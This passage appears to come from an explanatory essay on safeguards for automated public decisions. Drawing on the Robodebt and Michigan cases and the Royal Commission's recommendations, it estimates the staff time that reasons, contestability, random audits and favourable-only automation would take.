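These are good arguments, and they apply best when the state owes somebody something. A fast decision helps a family waiting for a benefit, even if the software occasionally pays the wrong person, but hearing about a fraud accusation sooner doesn't help a family that has no chance to reply. Michigan and Australia mostly used automation to take money back, sometimes years after paying it, so they had little urgent reason to accept the risk of error.

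Fining companies is a harder case, because slow enforcement also hurts their customers. If the regulator takes three years to act against Marta's bank, the bank may turn down thousands more people in the meantime. But most of that delay comes from the investigation, and giving the bank a month to answer adds little. Consistent enforcement also helps only if the rule is sound, and Robodebt applied a flawed rule consistently.

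### What safeguards cost in staff time

An office can estimate in advance how much staff time a safeguard will take. Suppose it makes 10,000 benefit decisions a year, and a person would need one hour for each. The figures in the table are invented but plausible.

| Safeguard | Assumption | Staff hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides everything | One hour per case | 10,000 |
| Reasons | Software drafts them and a person spends three minutes on each | 500 |
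| Contestability | One person in ten objects, and each objection takes two hours | 2,000 |
| Random human audit | 500 files, one hour each | 500 |
| Automation only in the person's favour | Software grants 6,000 claims and staff decide the other 4,000 | 4,000 |

Giving reasons takes little effort and helps people spot mistakes. If the letter to the student had shown that the department divided her yearly pay by 26, she would have seen the problem at once. Language models can write such letters easily, but a fluent explanation may not describe how the system reached its result. The reasons should therefore come from the recorded facts and the rule the system applied.

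The staff time needed to handle objections depends on how accurate the software is. If 93 per cent of the 10,000 decisions were wrong and everyone affected objected, the objections would take 18,600 hours, almost twice as long as deciding every case by hand. This gives an agency a reason to improve its software, but also a temptation to make objecting difficult. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people have a clear path to review, and that agencies not collect a debt while a person disputes it unless the law expressly allows them to. Pausing collection takes hardly any staff time, though the government gets its money later.

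A random audit can quickly reveal a very high error rate. At Michigan's error rate, a sample of 20 files would have contained 18 or 19 false accusations, and at two hours a file, checking them would have taken one person a week. If the error rate is 5 per cent, a sample of 500 usually gives an estimate within two percentage points of the true rate. But an audit corrects only the sampled files unless somebody acts on the result.

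The auditor also has to compare decisions with the law and with what people really earned. Robodebt would have passed a check of whether the software followed its instructions, because it averaged people's pay as designed. It helps if the auditor does not work for the agency. The Board of Veterans' Appeals, for example, had reason to define errors narrowly when it checked its own work. The Royal Commission wanted a public body with the power to audit automated decisions, and wanted agencies to open their rules and algorithms to independent experts.

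Automating only favourable decisions prevents the worst harm, because only staff can accuse or refuse anybody. It saves less time than the table suggests, since the 4,000 claims left for staff are the difficult ones. It also costs public money when the software grants claims it should not, as happened with some American survivors' benefits. It does not work for disputes between two parties, such as Marta and her bank, because a decision in one side's favour goes against the other.

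An office that gave reasons for its automated decisions, let people contest them and ran an audit would spend 3,000 hours a year, compared with 10,000 for deciding everything by hand. If three people in ten objected, it would spend 7,000. Having a person approve every decision as well could use up most of the remaining time saved, and might add little protection if that person has two minutes per file and tends to accept the software's suggestions.

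Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice After the Robodebt Royal Commission* that Australia's reforms since the scandal protect individual rights better but do little about the deeper causes. One of those causes was the savings target. Robodebt's designers promised savings that depended on keeping staff out of the process, so every hour spent on a safeguard would have made the scheme look less successful. Budgeting from the start for the staff time needed to explain decisions, handle objections and conduct audits would remove some of that pressure, and some schemes would then no longer seem worth running.
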